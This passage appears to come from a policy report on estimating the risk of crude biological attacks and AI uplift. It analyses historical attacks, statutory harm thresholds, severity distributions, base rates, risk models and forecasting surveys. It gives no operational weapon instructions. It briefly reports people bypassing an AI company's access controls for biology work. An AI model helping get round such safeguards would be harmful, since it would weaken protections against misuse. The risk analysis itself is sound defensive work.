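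The CB-1 row looks odd because that threshold depends on how much harm the weapon could do, not on how many people it harmed. Military programmes planned to kill on a large scale with anthrax, though this has not happened in practice, so all three anthrax cases might qualify under the looser reading of CB-1. The anthrax release that harmed nobody would then be more likely to qualify than the attack that made 751 people ill.

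### Were the Oregon poisonings "serious injury" to more than fifty people?

If "serious injury" means admission to hospital, the Oregon attack seriously injured 45 people, six short of the 51 that the state laws require. Another 706 people were ill but were not admitted. If six of them, fewer than 1%, also counted as seriously injured, the total would reach 51.

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so a court might look at how other laws use similar terms, and those laws differ. California's workplace-safety law treats an injury or illness as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests, which would keep the Oregon total at 45 or below. The federal criminal definition of "serious bodily injury" includes injuries that involve a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, or lasting loss of the use of a limb, an organ or a mental faculty. Some of the 45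 hospitalized patients might not meet that definition, while some who suffered badly at home might meet it because of their pain.

The number of hospital beds also affects how many people are admitted. A doctor in a small town with full wards sends home patients whom a large city hospital would admit. An assessor who measures harm by admissions is therefore partly measuring hospital capacity, so it helps to record how many people sought care as well.

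The threshold also requires the harm to come from a single incident. The commune contaminated food at ten restaurants over several weeks, but treating this as one incident seems the more natural reading, because one group carried out a single plan in one town. If each restaurant were counted separately, the 45 admissions would be split into smaller groups, and probably none would reach the threshold, even on a generous view of serious injury.

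The state laws define a risk, however, so an assessor has to judge whether an attack like the one in Oregon could foreseeably cause serious injury to more than fifty people. It clearly could. If someone repeated the attack many times, and the number of people hospitalized averaged 45 and varied only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), about one repeat in five would put more than fifty people in hospital. Real outbreaks vary more than that, which would raise the proportion.

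The Oregon attack therefore probably caused slightly too little harm to meet the threshold but posed enough risk to qualify. The statute's test is about risk, so an assessor who records only that 45 people were admitted to hospital, below the threshold, has not applied it.

### Were the 2001 letters a billion-dollar property loss from one incident?

The letters had too few victims to meet the casualty threshold on any reading. Even if all 22 patients count as seriously injured or dead, the total is 29 short. Bad reactions to preventive antibiotics might add a few more casualties, but probably not 29.

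The cost is harder to judge. Researchers at Concordia University, cited by Security Magazine, estimated that making buildings safe cost $320 million, including testing in 26 buildings and decontamination in seven. Decontaminating the Brentwood postal centre in Washington alone cost about $130 million. Medical spending came to roughly $177 million, and the largest share went on preventive treatment that people sought for themselves. Estimates for the medical and clean-up response together run to nearly $1 billion.

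These figures are hard to reconcile because each estimate includes different things. Clean-up and medical care together come to $497 million, about half of the largest estimate. A reader who sees that the letters "cost a billion dollars" therefore needs to check what the billion includes before comparing it with a statutory threshold.

Only damage to or loss of property counts toward California's $1 billion threshold, so the medical spending is excluded. The $320 million decontamination cost is probably a fair measure of the damage to the buildings, but it is less than a third of the threshold. To exceed the threshold, a lawyer would have to include the lost use of the buildings while they were closed and put a large value on it.

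American consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since 2001, and the state laws don't adjust their $1 billion threshold for inflation. If the same letters arrived today, the clean-up might cost close to $600 million and the whole response well over $1 billion. Property damage alone would still fall below the threshold, even though the total would exceed it.

The single-incident clause would add to the difficulty, because an epidemiologist might count two outbreaks in what a prosecutor would treat as one campaign. The four envelopes that investigators recovered were postmarked 18 September or 9 October. Jernigan and colleagues linked eleven cases to the first mailing and eight to the second, and nobody fell ill for 13 days between the two groups. But the bacteria from all the sites were indistinguishable, and the FBI concluded that one person had sent everything.

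Researchers who count attacks would divide the letters further. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database that defines an event as an attack on one target, in one city, on one day. The database records the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, and by the same rule the letters would be several events, none with many victims. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because an assessor who applies severity figures from such a database to a statute may unknowingly be using two different meanings of "incident".

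On balance, the letters don't meet the state definitions, mainly because most of their cost wasn't damage to property. A ruling that both mailings were one incident wouldn't change that.

### Models of a large anthrax release

Published models give far higher numbers. In *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970), a World Health Organization expert group estimated that an anthrax attack on a large city could kill roughly 100,000 people and sicken even more. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on science, estimated 130,000 to 3 million deaths in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). *Emergency Response to an Anthrax Attack* (Wein, Craft and Kaplan, 2003) estimated more than 100,000 deaths in a very large city even after an emergency response.

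Wein and his co-authors found that the measures that saved the most lives were getting antibiotics quickly to everyone who might have inhaled spores, before they felt ill, and adding hospital capacity for those already sick. Better sensors and rules about whom to treat first helped much less. A study that St. Louis Public Radio covered ten years after the letters similarly concluded that a major release over a city could put "hundreds of thousands of people" at risk unless they had quick access to the right antibiotics. It gave a death rate of close to 100% for untreated inhalational anthrax.

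In the 2001 anthrax attacks, 45% of patients with inhalational anthrax died despite treatment, which often started late. The response to the letter sent to Senator Tom Daschle shows how much early treatment can matter. His staff opened it on 15 October, recognised the danger and began antibiotics promptly. Investigators took nasal swabs from 625 people who might have been exposed in the building and found spores in 28. None of the 22 people who fell ill in the attacks worked in the senator's office. Four postal workers in the Washington area had no warning, because nobody had opened an envelope of powder in front of them. They began falling ill on 16 October, and two of them died.

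The modellers all assumed that an attacker had already produced the agent and released it over a city, and then estimated how many people would die. That is a sensible way to plan how many antibiotics to stockpile, but it leaves out the obstacles that make most crude attacks fail. Their estimates apply only to competent, large-scale attacks, and the modellers did not estimate how often a person with little skill or money would get that far.

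Treating any success as a complete one leads to enormous errors. Suppose an assessor decides that one crude attempt in twenty succeeds and uses a model's estimate of 100,000 deaths for each success. The expected harm is then 5,000 deaths per attempt. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They found 33, which killed nine people in total, or about 0.27 per attack. The assessor's figure is some 18,000 times higher. A short history can miss rare disasters, so 0.27 may be too low, but a gap that large comes mainly from assuming that every success causes the full 100,000 deaths.

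States with large programmes have also caused far fewer casualties than the models predict. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found an average of 330 casualties per attack in the records of Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns before and during the Second World War, though one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The attacks used different agents and the records are poor, so this evidence can't refute a model of anthrax. It does suggest that even a well-resourced attacker usually does much less harm than models predict.

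For crude attacks, the models are best used to estimate the upper end of the range of harm, which is how bad an attack could be if the attacker overcame every difficulty. This estimate is useful as long as the assessor gives a separate probability for that happening.

### Stating severity as a distribution

A single "typical" death toll leaves out most of what an assessor needs, because casualties vary so widely between attacks. Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 terrorist attacks with any kind of weapon since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. The average number of casualties was about 12. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 93, and the worst attack had 5,213 casualties. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if human heights kept their actual average but varied like this, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

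The usual way to describe such data is to give the probability that an attack does *at least* a certain amount of harm. Statisticians call this an exceedance probability. Clauset and colleagues found that, above a minimum size, the probability followed a power law:

P(harm ≥ x) = P(harm ≥ m) × (x / m)^(−k)

Here m is the size at which the pattern starts, and k controls how quickly larger attacks become rarer. The published exponent, α, equals k + 1. For deaths and injuries together, m was 47 and k was 1.48. About 4.4% of the attacks reached 47 casualties, and each tenfold increase in size made attacks about thirty times as rare.

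For a threshold of more than fifty casualties, setting x to 51 in the formula gives a probability of about 3.9%, so roughly one casualty-causing terrorist attack in 25 had more than fifty dead and injured. The share with more than fifty dead and *seriously* injured would be lower, because the database includes minor injuries. The attacks were mostly carried out with bombs and guns, so an assessor can use the method for biological attacks much more safely than the numbers.

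The average depends heavily on the tail. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, citing earlier research, used a k of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which makes an attack a thousand times deadlier only about 32 times as rare. Clauset and colleagues' value for deaths from all weapons was 1.38, which makes such an attack about 14,000 times as rare.

The next table shows how this affects expected harm. For simplicity, it assumes that every attack kills at least one person, that the power law holds from one death upward, and that no attack can kill more people than the limit in the first column.

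| Most deaths possible in one attack | Average deaths per attack if k = 0.5 | Average deaths per attack if k = 1.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 3.6 |

The limit on attack size hardly matters with the steeper tail, because very large attacks are too rare to move the average, but with the flatter tail almost all the expected harm comes from the largest attacks the assessor is willing to consider. An expected-harm figure for biological attacks can therefore depend almost entirely on the limit the assessor chose.

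There are good reasons to doubt that a k of 0.5 applies to crude biological attacks. It comes from a category that mixes chemical and biological weapons, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of a very large attack is Aum Shinrikyo's, which used sarin, a chemical weapon. They also call their extrapolation "naive" and offer it only as a rough guide to orders of magnitude. A crude attack with a non-contagious agent can't harm more people than it exposes, so the distribution of harm must have an upper limit, which may be quite low if the attacker has poor means of delivery. An assessor should set this limit by estimating how many people the attack in the scenario could reach, and should explain that choice.

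A statement about severity need only give the share of attacks that harm nobody, the share that pass each threshold under consideration, the limit, and the source of each figure. Multiplying the share that pass a threshold by the number of attacks expected each year gives the exceedance frequency, which is the number of attacks expected to pass that threshold each year.

### How much can so few cases show?

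The 33 attacks that Tin and colleagues found caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. If the database uses the usual figure of 751 injuries for the Oregon case, that case accounts for 93% of the injuries. The 2001 anthrax letters account for five of the deaths. Without those two cases, fifty years of recorded biological terrorism would include only four deaths and fewer than forty injuries.

So at most one of the 33 attacks had more than fifty victims, even counting every illness. One in 33 is 3%, but with so few cases the standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1% to about 16%. None had more than a thousand victims, but the true chance of an attack exceeding that number could still be nearly 9%. These ranges also assume that the attacks were independent and that future attackers will resemble past ones. The second assumption is doubtful here, because the purpose is to find out what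 AI might change.

Even the number of cases is uncertain. CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives 38 biological events in the same database over the same years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events. A second database, which also includes plots and attempts to acquire an agent, has 107. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's CSET told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" bioattacks in history. Each count may be right under its own rules for what to include. But if an assessor divides casualties from one source by the number of attacks in another, the average harm per attack can change several times over.

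Batalis argued that security researchers can compare huge numbers of successful and failed cyberattacks, but there are too few biological cases to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. It is also unknown whether attacks have done little harm because the attackers lacked skill, weren't trying to kill many people, or were unlucky. The Oregon commune wanted to keep voters at home, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of how much harm its members could have done if they had wanted to kill.

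Some failed attacks are never recorded because they harm nobody and the attacker tells nobody, so recorded attacks are probably more harmful on average than all attempts. The smell from the Tokyo release would have remained unexplained if the police hadn't caught the cult for something else. Clauset and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying only attacks with at least one casualty, which are harder to miss. Their results therefore describe only the severity of attacks that hurt someone, and an assessor who applies them to every attempt will overstate the harm.

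Missing cases can also push the estimate the other way. The Oregon attack looked like ordinary food poisoning for a year. If doctors have attributed other attacks to natural causes, the record omits some successes too. Those attacks likely caused common illnesses and had modest numbers of victims, because a cluster of inhalational anthrax would attract attention anywhere.

The record shows fairly firmly that most crude attacks have hurt few people or none, but it allows only a very uncertain estimate of how often exceptions will occur. The terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik argues that the lack of a mass-fatality attack with such materials so far doesn't rule one out tomorrow. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how likely one is.

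### Fear and disruption

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that the 2001 anthrax letters did not cause catastrophic illness or death but had "enormous economic and social consequences". According to a poll they cite, a third of Americans were taking precautions with their mail in late November 2001. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples, thousands of people working in Congress took antibiotics for weeks, and mail rooms closed around the country.

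None of this counts as death or serious injury, and very little counts as property damage. Under a definition based on those two measures, the letters are a small event, though most Americans would not remember them that way.

Fear is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack was. The Oregon attack had 34 times as many victims as the anthrax letters but caused no national alarm, because for a year nobody knew it was an attack. The letters arrived within weeks of 11 September, carried threats, and went to journalists and politicians. A similar attack in a calmer year might have frightened far fewer people. Fear also depends on how the authorities respond. The National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) found that a different organisation controlled each of the main contaminated sites, and that the public trusted some of their leaders more than others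 when they announced that a site was safe.

Assessors should report disruption alongside casualties, without converting it into a casualty figure. They can measure days of closure, the number of people given preventive medicine and the cost of the response, and readers can decide how much these matter. If assessors added an allowance for fear to the death toll, almost any publicised attack could cross almost any threshold.

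Hoaxes are another reason to keep the two apart. Security Magazine notes that the letters prompted copycat incidents for years afterwards. An envelope of harmless powder can empty a building, and sending one takes no knowledge of biology. An assessor who includes the cost of hoaxes in the harm from crude biological attacks will be counting damage that required neither a biological agent nor an AI model.

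## Estimating how often attacks are tried and succeed

To turn a distribution of harm into an annual risk, an assessor also needs to know how many attacks people attempt each year and how many succeed. Counts of past incidents are the only direct evidence on crude attacks. Analysts have also multiplied the probabilities of each step in an attack, modelled how many people could and would carry one out, or surveyed forecasters. The main recent model and survey both concern epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, so an assessor would have to change most of the inputs before using either for a crude attack.

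### What counts as an attempt

The number of "attempts" depends on whether an analyst counts people who looked for a biological agent but never found one, obtained one but lost interest, were arrested, or released one without hurting anybody. It also depends on whether the analyst counts hoaxers, who can force a building to close without ever having an agent.

CTC Sentinel found 38 biological events in the Global Terrorism Database, or about three every four years, and 107 in a broader database. The difference is partly because the Global Terrorism Database covers attacks and attempted attacks but not plots that ended earlier. Neither figure gives the number of hoaxes, which the Global Terrorism Database classifies separately as fake weapons.

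The estimated success rate depends heavily on which incidents count as attempts. Suppose the police in one country record 100 biological incidents over ten years: 60 hoaxes, 20 abandoned plots, 16 attacks that harm nobody, and 4 that hurt someone. If the four harmful attacks count as successes, the success rate is 4% of all incidents, 10% when hoaxes are excluded, and 20% when abandoned plots are excluded too.

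An assessor can use any of these definitions, as long as the number of attempts and the success rate are based on the same one. An assessor who applies the 20% success rate to all ten incidents a year would get two harmful attacks a year instead of the correct figure of 0.4.

Righetti's 2025 GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain unconventional weapons. The database lists 130 attempts to obtain a biological weapon, of which 26 (20%) succeeded. Individuals acting alone succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%). An older collection that Righetti cites has 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century, and in eight of them (57%) the terrorists obtained one.

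"Success" in all these figures means getting hold of a weapon, not using it or hurting anyone. The Global Terrorism Database already leaves out most failures, so applying the 20% to its 38 events would discount for those failures twice. Righetti also expects such collections to overstate success, since many failures go unrecorded.

Ricin, a plant toxin that does not spread from person to person, gives some idea of how many attempts may be missing from public databases. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the real number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. State and local police don't have to report foiled plots to any national register, so nobody outside government can check that estimate. If the specialists are right, public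 databases are a poor guide to how many people try crude attacks, though probably a better guide to how many succeed.

For the state laws' threshold, the most useful base rate is the number of attacks a year with more than fifty victims. The record from 1970 to 2019 has at most one, the Oregon poisonings. One attack in fifty years is a rate of 0.02 a year, but an estimate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one attack every 2,000 years to one every nine. No attack in the record had more than a thousand victims, but that is still consistent with a rate of such attacks as high as one every 17 years.

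The base rate also depends on the starting year. Righetti uses incidents from 1993 to 2024 for one of his estimates, which is reasonable for his purpose. But starting a count of crude attacks in 1993 would exclude the Oregon attack and leave a base rate of zero.

### The Homeland Security event tree

With so few incidents to count, the US Department of Homeland Security relied on expert judgement for its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 agents. A 2004 presidential directive had called for regular assessments, and the department planned a new one every two years.

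The department's analysts used an event tree, a method engineers developed to study accidents at places like nuclear power stations. Each fork in the tree is a question, such as whether a group chooses a biological weapon, whether it obtains the agent, or whether the police stop it. Experts give a probability for each answer, assuming that everything earlier on the path has happened. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, estimate the harm at its end, and add up the results for all the paths.

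Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group starts planning an attack once every five years. It has a 20% chance of obtaining the agent, then a 50% chance of avoiding arrest, a 10% chance of a release that hurts anyone, and a 30% chance that such a release harms more than fifty people:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006

That is about one attack above the threshold every 1,700 years. If the experts were wrong by a factor of two, in the same direction, about each of the last four numbers, the rate could be as high as one attack in about 100 years or as low as one in about 27,000.

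Multiplying the probabilities of each step also magnifies small differences between two versions of the same path. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) divides an attack into five steps, from the first idea to delivery. In place of real probabilities, Walsh used experts' scores for written answers in an OpenAI study, where half the participants had a chatbot. With an assumed toll of 100,000 deaths, the expected harm was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, although Walsh says OpenAI found no statistical difference between the groups. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 35% to 44% roughly triples the overall chance, from about 0.5% to about 1.7%. Walsh offered the numbers only to show how the method works, and he noted that being able to write a plan is different from being able to carry it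 out.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the department's method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. Its main objection was that terrorists adapt. Unlike a failing valve in a power station, an attacker can look at a country's defences and choose a different agent, target or weapon. Assigning a fixed probability to each of the attacker's choices doesn't account for this. The committee wanted models in which attackers pursue their own aims and respond to what the defenders do.

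The committee also criticised how the department handled uncertainty. Experts had supplied detailed probability distributions for questions on which there was hardly any evidence, and the complicated calculations that followed made the results look more precise than the inputs justified. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

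The department revised the method and extended it to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while researchers continued to argue about it. Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended event trees as one useful tool among several. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker's choices depend on what the attacker knows and believes, which an outside expert can't reduce to a probability. Drawing on this debate, Righetti advises keeping the model simple enough for others to inspect, explaining the threat in words as well as numbers, and consulting experts who disagree with each other.

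Someone who wants to hurt people and has little skill can usually find a gun, a knife or a vehicle. If an AI company's safeguards make a biological attack harder, some of those people will switch weapons, so the safeguards will prevent less harm than the fall in biological attacks suggests. Similarly, some of the people who use AI for a biological attack would otherwise have attacked in another way. An assessor interested in total harm should subtract the harm they would have done anyway, though nobody has a good estimate of it.

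### Righetti's model of lone attackers

AI companies' tests measure what a model can do, and Righetti built his model to convert test results into an annual risk. He considers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
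- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people, because biologists with doctorates are few but much more capable than everyone else. The table gives his central estimates, first without AI and then with an AI system that, in two tests, raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

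| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

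Together, the three groups account for about 0.008 capable attempts a year without AI and 0.056 with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.15% to about 1%. He estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume the AI system has no safeguards.

Less-skilled people account for most of the increase. On these estimates, biologists with doctorates make about three-quarters of the attempts by people able to make a virus without AI, but about a fifth with it. AI raises the number of such people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to try.

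About two-fifths of the final risk depends on an assumption about motives that laboratory tests can't confirm or refute. Righetti doubles the share of non-specialists who would try, reasoning that a better chance of success will attract more people. Without the doubling, the probability with AI would be about 0.7% a year.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the annual probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the ranges overlap. His range for the share of biologists who would try spans a factor of a hundred. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions) reviewed his work and reached somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

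His figure of 2,000 expected deaths is the median of his simulations. The expected value is an average, so a few simulated epidemics with very high death tolls would pull it above the median. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750.

Righetti excludes anthrax and writes that it needs separate analysis. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years, and gives the 2001 anthrax letters as an example that doesn't qualify. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside his definition of a lone attacker because more than five of its members worked on weapons. None of the four cases from Oregon, Tokyo, the American postal system and Sverdlovsk would count in his model.

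The rise from 0.15% to 1% covers only epidemics, so it is not evidence about crude attacks with non-contagious agents. Righetti did not leave those attacks out because he found that they don't matter. He chose epidemics partly because they could kill over 100,000 people, and he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

An assessor could keep the model's structure for crude attacks but would have to replace nearly all the numbers. The skills and obstacles would be different, so the estimates of who could succeed would need new evidence. More people would probably be willing to try, since an attacker who wants to hurt a particular group has less reason to fear infecting friends and supporters. The share of attacks that harm more than a stated number of people would replace the chance of an epidemic and the death toll of a pandemic. Nobody appears to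 have published a version of the model for crude attacks and AI.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at $100 billion, which he takes to be the threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The 12,000 figure is an average over many possible years, most of which would have no epidemic. By the same reasoning, crude attacks would have to kill thousands of people a year on average to meet that threshold, but biological terrorism killed nine people in the fifty years that Tin and colleagues studied.

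### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. The institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the study as the largest of its kind.

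The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The panel then estimated the risk if AI systems reached various levels of ability. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%, but fell back to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in place. AI companies would have to keep their models proprietary and defend them against attempts to get round their restrictions, and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

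Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had estimated a 1.5% risk for a hypothetical future and might have changed that estimate if they had known how soon the test result would come, so the result does not show that the real risk is 1.5%. But the panel's misjudgment of how fast AI is improving is a reason to have less confidence in its baseline.

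Such estimates vary widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that asked 77 forecasters for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After a laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI for novices, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and nine raising it.

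Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-caused" included accidents, such as a laboratory leak. States and large organisations could also cause an outbreak of this kind. The median of 0.3% in their survey is therefore not a forecast of terrorism, let alone of terrorism by people with little skill.

The 0.3% is close to Righetti's 0.15%, but the two results are not independent because he used answers from the institute's 2025 survey as one source for several of his inputs. The figures also measure different things, since he counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths and includes only deliberate attacks by very small groups.

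The main difficulty with using the survey for crude attacks is its high harm threshold. An attack with sixty victims would not change the survey's outcome, and neither would a hundred such attacks. Researchers could instead ask forecasters a question with a lower threshold, such as the chance that a biological attack seriously injures more than fifty people in 2028. Forecasters would have a better historical record to work from, and because such attacks are probably more common, researchers would learn sooner whether the forecasts were accurate.

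### Who has asked an AI model for help

AI companies can see some attempts before an attack happens. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. Three cases involved research on viruses, and two involved venoms or toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts, which it says belonged to working scientists who had bypassed its controls on access from countries it doesn't serve.

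None of the five was a beginner looking for a crude weapon. All the work had possible peaceful uses, such as drugs and vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It finds some of the cases worrying because of the institutions involved or because users hid what they were doing. But a scientist in a country where a useful product is unavailable may have ordinary reasons for hiding, and outsiders cannot judge the cases for themselves because Anthropic withheld the names and countries.

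In a wider search, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither this count nor the number of cases described, five, can serve as a base rate for attacks, because the search concerned state institutions and the company chose the five cases as notable examples.

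The five cases in Anthropic's report include no beginners, but that is weak evidence that beginners aren't asking for help. Anthropic considers open malicious intent a sign that a user is unsophisticated, and it chose to write about users whose purposes were harder to judge. Its filters are also meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so a novice's attempt may end when the request is blocked. The report doesn't state how many such requests the filters blocked, or how many came from people who said they wanted to hurt someone. Those figures would be better evidence about crude attacks than the five cases are, even though they would include requests from people who were joking, writing novels or testing the filters.

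### Too few willing, or too few able?

Biological attacks may be rare because few people want to carry one out, or because few people can. The reason matters because AI mainly changes what people can do.

Attacks may be rare because few people with the skills to carry them out want to. If Righetti is right that about 89,000 people could make a known virus today, nearly all of them have chosen not to use one as a weapon. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs and guns get it with less trouble. A contagious disease might also kill the attacker's own supporters. In CTC Sentinel, Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek argued that COVID-19 had probably discouraged most terrorist groups from using biological weapons, partly by showing how hard a contagious agent is to control.

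That last argument is much weaker for a non-contagious agent. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS told their scientists to work on weapons that do not spread from person to person. Some of the reluctance that makes a deliberate pandemic unlikely could therefore lead an attacker to choose anthrax or a toxin instead.

Other evidence suggests that would-be attackers lack the ability. In the database that Righetti used, 104 of the 130 attempts to obtain a biological weapon failed, and he says the most common explanation for why terrorists have not caused an epidemic is technical difficulty. These failures are more relevant to crude attacks than anything in his model, because they include attempts with non-contagious agents. They also show that some people do want such weapons.

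The two explanations are hard to separate because people who expect to fail often don't try. Partly for that reason, Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates. He also estimates that of the people who put in a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. On those figures, an AI model that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the share of people who stayed until the end, without making anyone more hostile.

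Suppose crude attacks with some agent hurt people once every twenty years. That could happen because 0.3 people a year try and one in six succeeds, or because ten people a year try and one in 200 succeeds. The figure of 0.3 is the public count of attempts for ricin, ten is the specialists' guess, and the success rates are invented.

| | Few people try | Many people try |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.3 | 10 |
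| Success rate without AI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 200 |
| Harmful attacks a year without AI | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| If AI adds five percentage points to the success rate | 0.065 | 0.55 |
| If AI doubles the success rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both columns have the same history of harmful attacks, so that history can't show which is right. If AI adds five percentage points to everyone's chance of success, harmful attacks become 30% more common in the column with fewer attempts and eleven times as common in the column with more. If AI instead doubles the success rate, harmful attacks double in both columns. An assessor therefore needs to know how AI changes the success rate as well as how many people try.

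Lack of ability probably does more to explain why crude attacks are rare than why deliberate pandemics are, because many more people have tried to obtain non-contagious agents and most of them failed. If so, AI assistance could make crude attacks noticeably more common. It is less clear that it would lead to many attacks with more than fifty victims, since a person who succeeds may be trying to poison one relative or frighten one office. The table's count of attempts includes such people, so an assessor working with the state laws would want to count those targeting a crowd separately.

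The answer also affects which precautions are worth taking. If few people are willing, police and intelligence services can prevent most attacks by finding them, and AI companies help mainly by reporting suspicious users. If many are willing but unable, restrictions on what a model will explain matter much more, and a test showing that beginners have become capable is a serious warning. Governments hold unpublished records of plots, and AI companies hold records of the requests they refuse. Even rough annual totals from both would narrow the estimate of 0.3 to ten attempts a year more than another survey about pandemics would.

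## Measuring what AI adds to the baseline

How much an AI model adds to an attacker's chance of success depends on the baseline. Evaluators compare the model with the internet alone, the tools available in a fixed past year, or the other AI models on the market. A model that looks dangerous compared with the internet alone can look harmless compared with its competitors.

### Choosing a baseline

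Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attempts at a crude attack succeed when the attacker has only the internet. The success rate is 12% for attackers who also have the best AI models of 2023, and 15% for those who have competitors' best current models. A developer is about to release a model that would raise the rate to 16%.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Increase in percentage points | Success rate with the new model, as a multiple of the baseline |
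|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 10% | 6 | 1.6 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 4 | 1.33 |
| Other models on the market | 15% | 1 | 1.07 |

The developer could honestly report that the model makes success 60% more likely, or 7% more likely.

Most trials use the internet alone as the baseline, which shows the full effect of having an AI model. But few attackers are now limited to an internet without AI, and evaluators have to work hard to recreate one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes using firewalls to block chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages, but four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally.

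Measuring against OpenAI's 2021 baseline gives nearly the same result as measuring against the internet alone, because ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Anthropic's example of a 2023 baseline gives a smaller uplift, because attackers already had some help from AI that year. Anthropic gives that example only for CB-2, so an assessor who uses it for crude attacks is applying it outside its original scope. Evaluators also can't fully recreate a past year, because they can give the control group an old model but can't easily find participants who have never used a newer one.

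Comparing a model with its competitors shows whether releasing it would increase the risk. The result can change even if the model doesn't, because it depends on which models other companies offer and how they safeguard them. An attacker benefits only from what a competitor's model will answer, so an assessor who compares raw ability may include help in the baseline that the competitor's model would refuse to give. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and try to remove the safeguards.

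### Marginal risk and absolute risk

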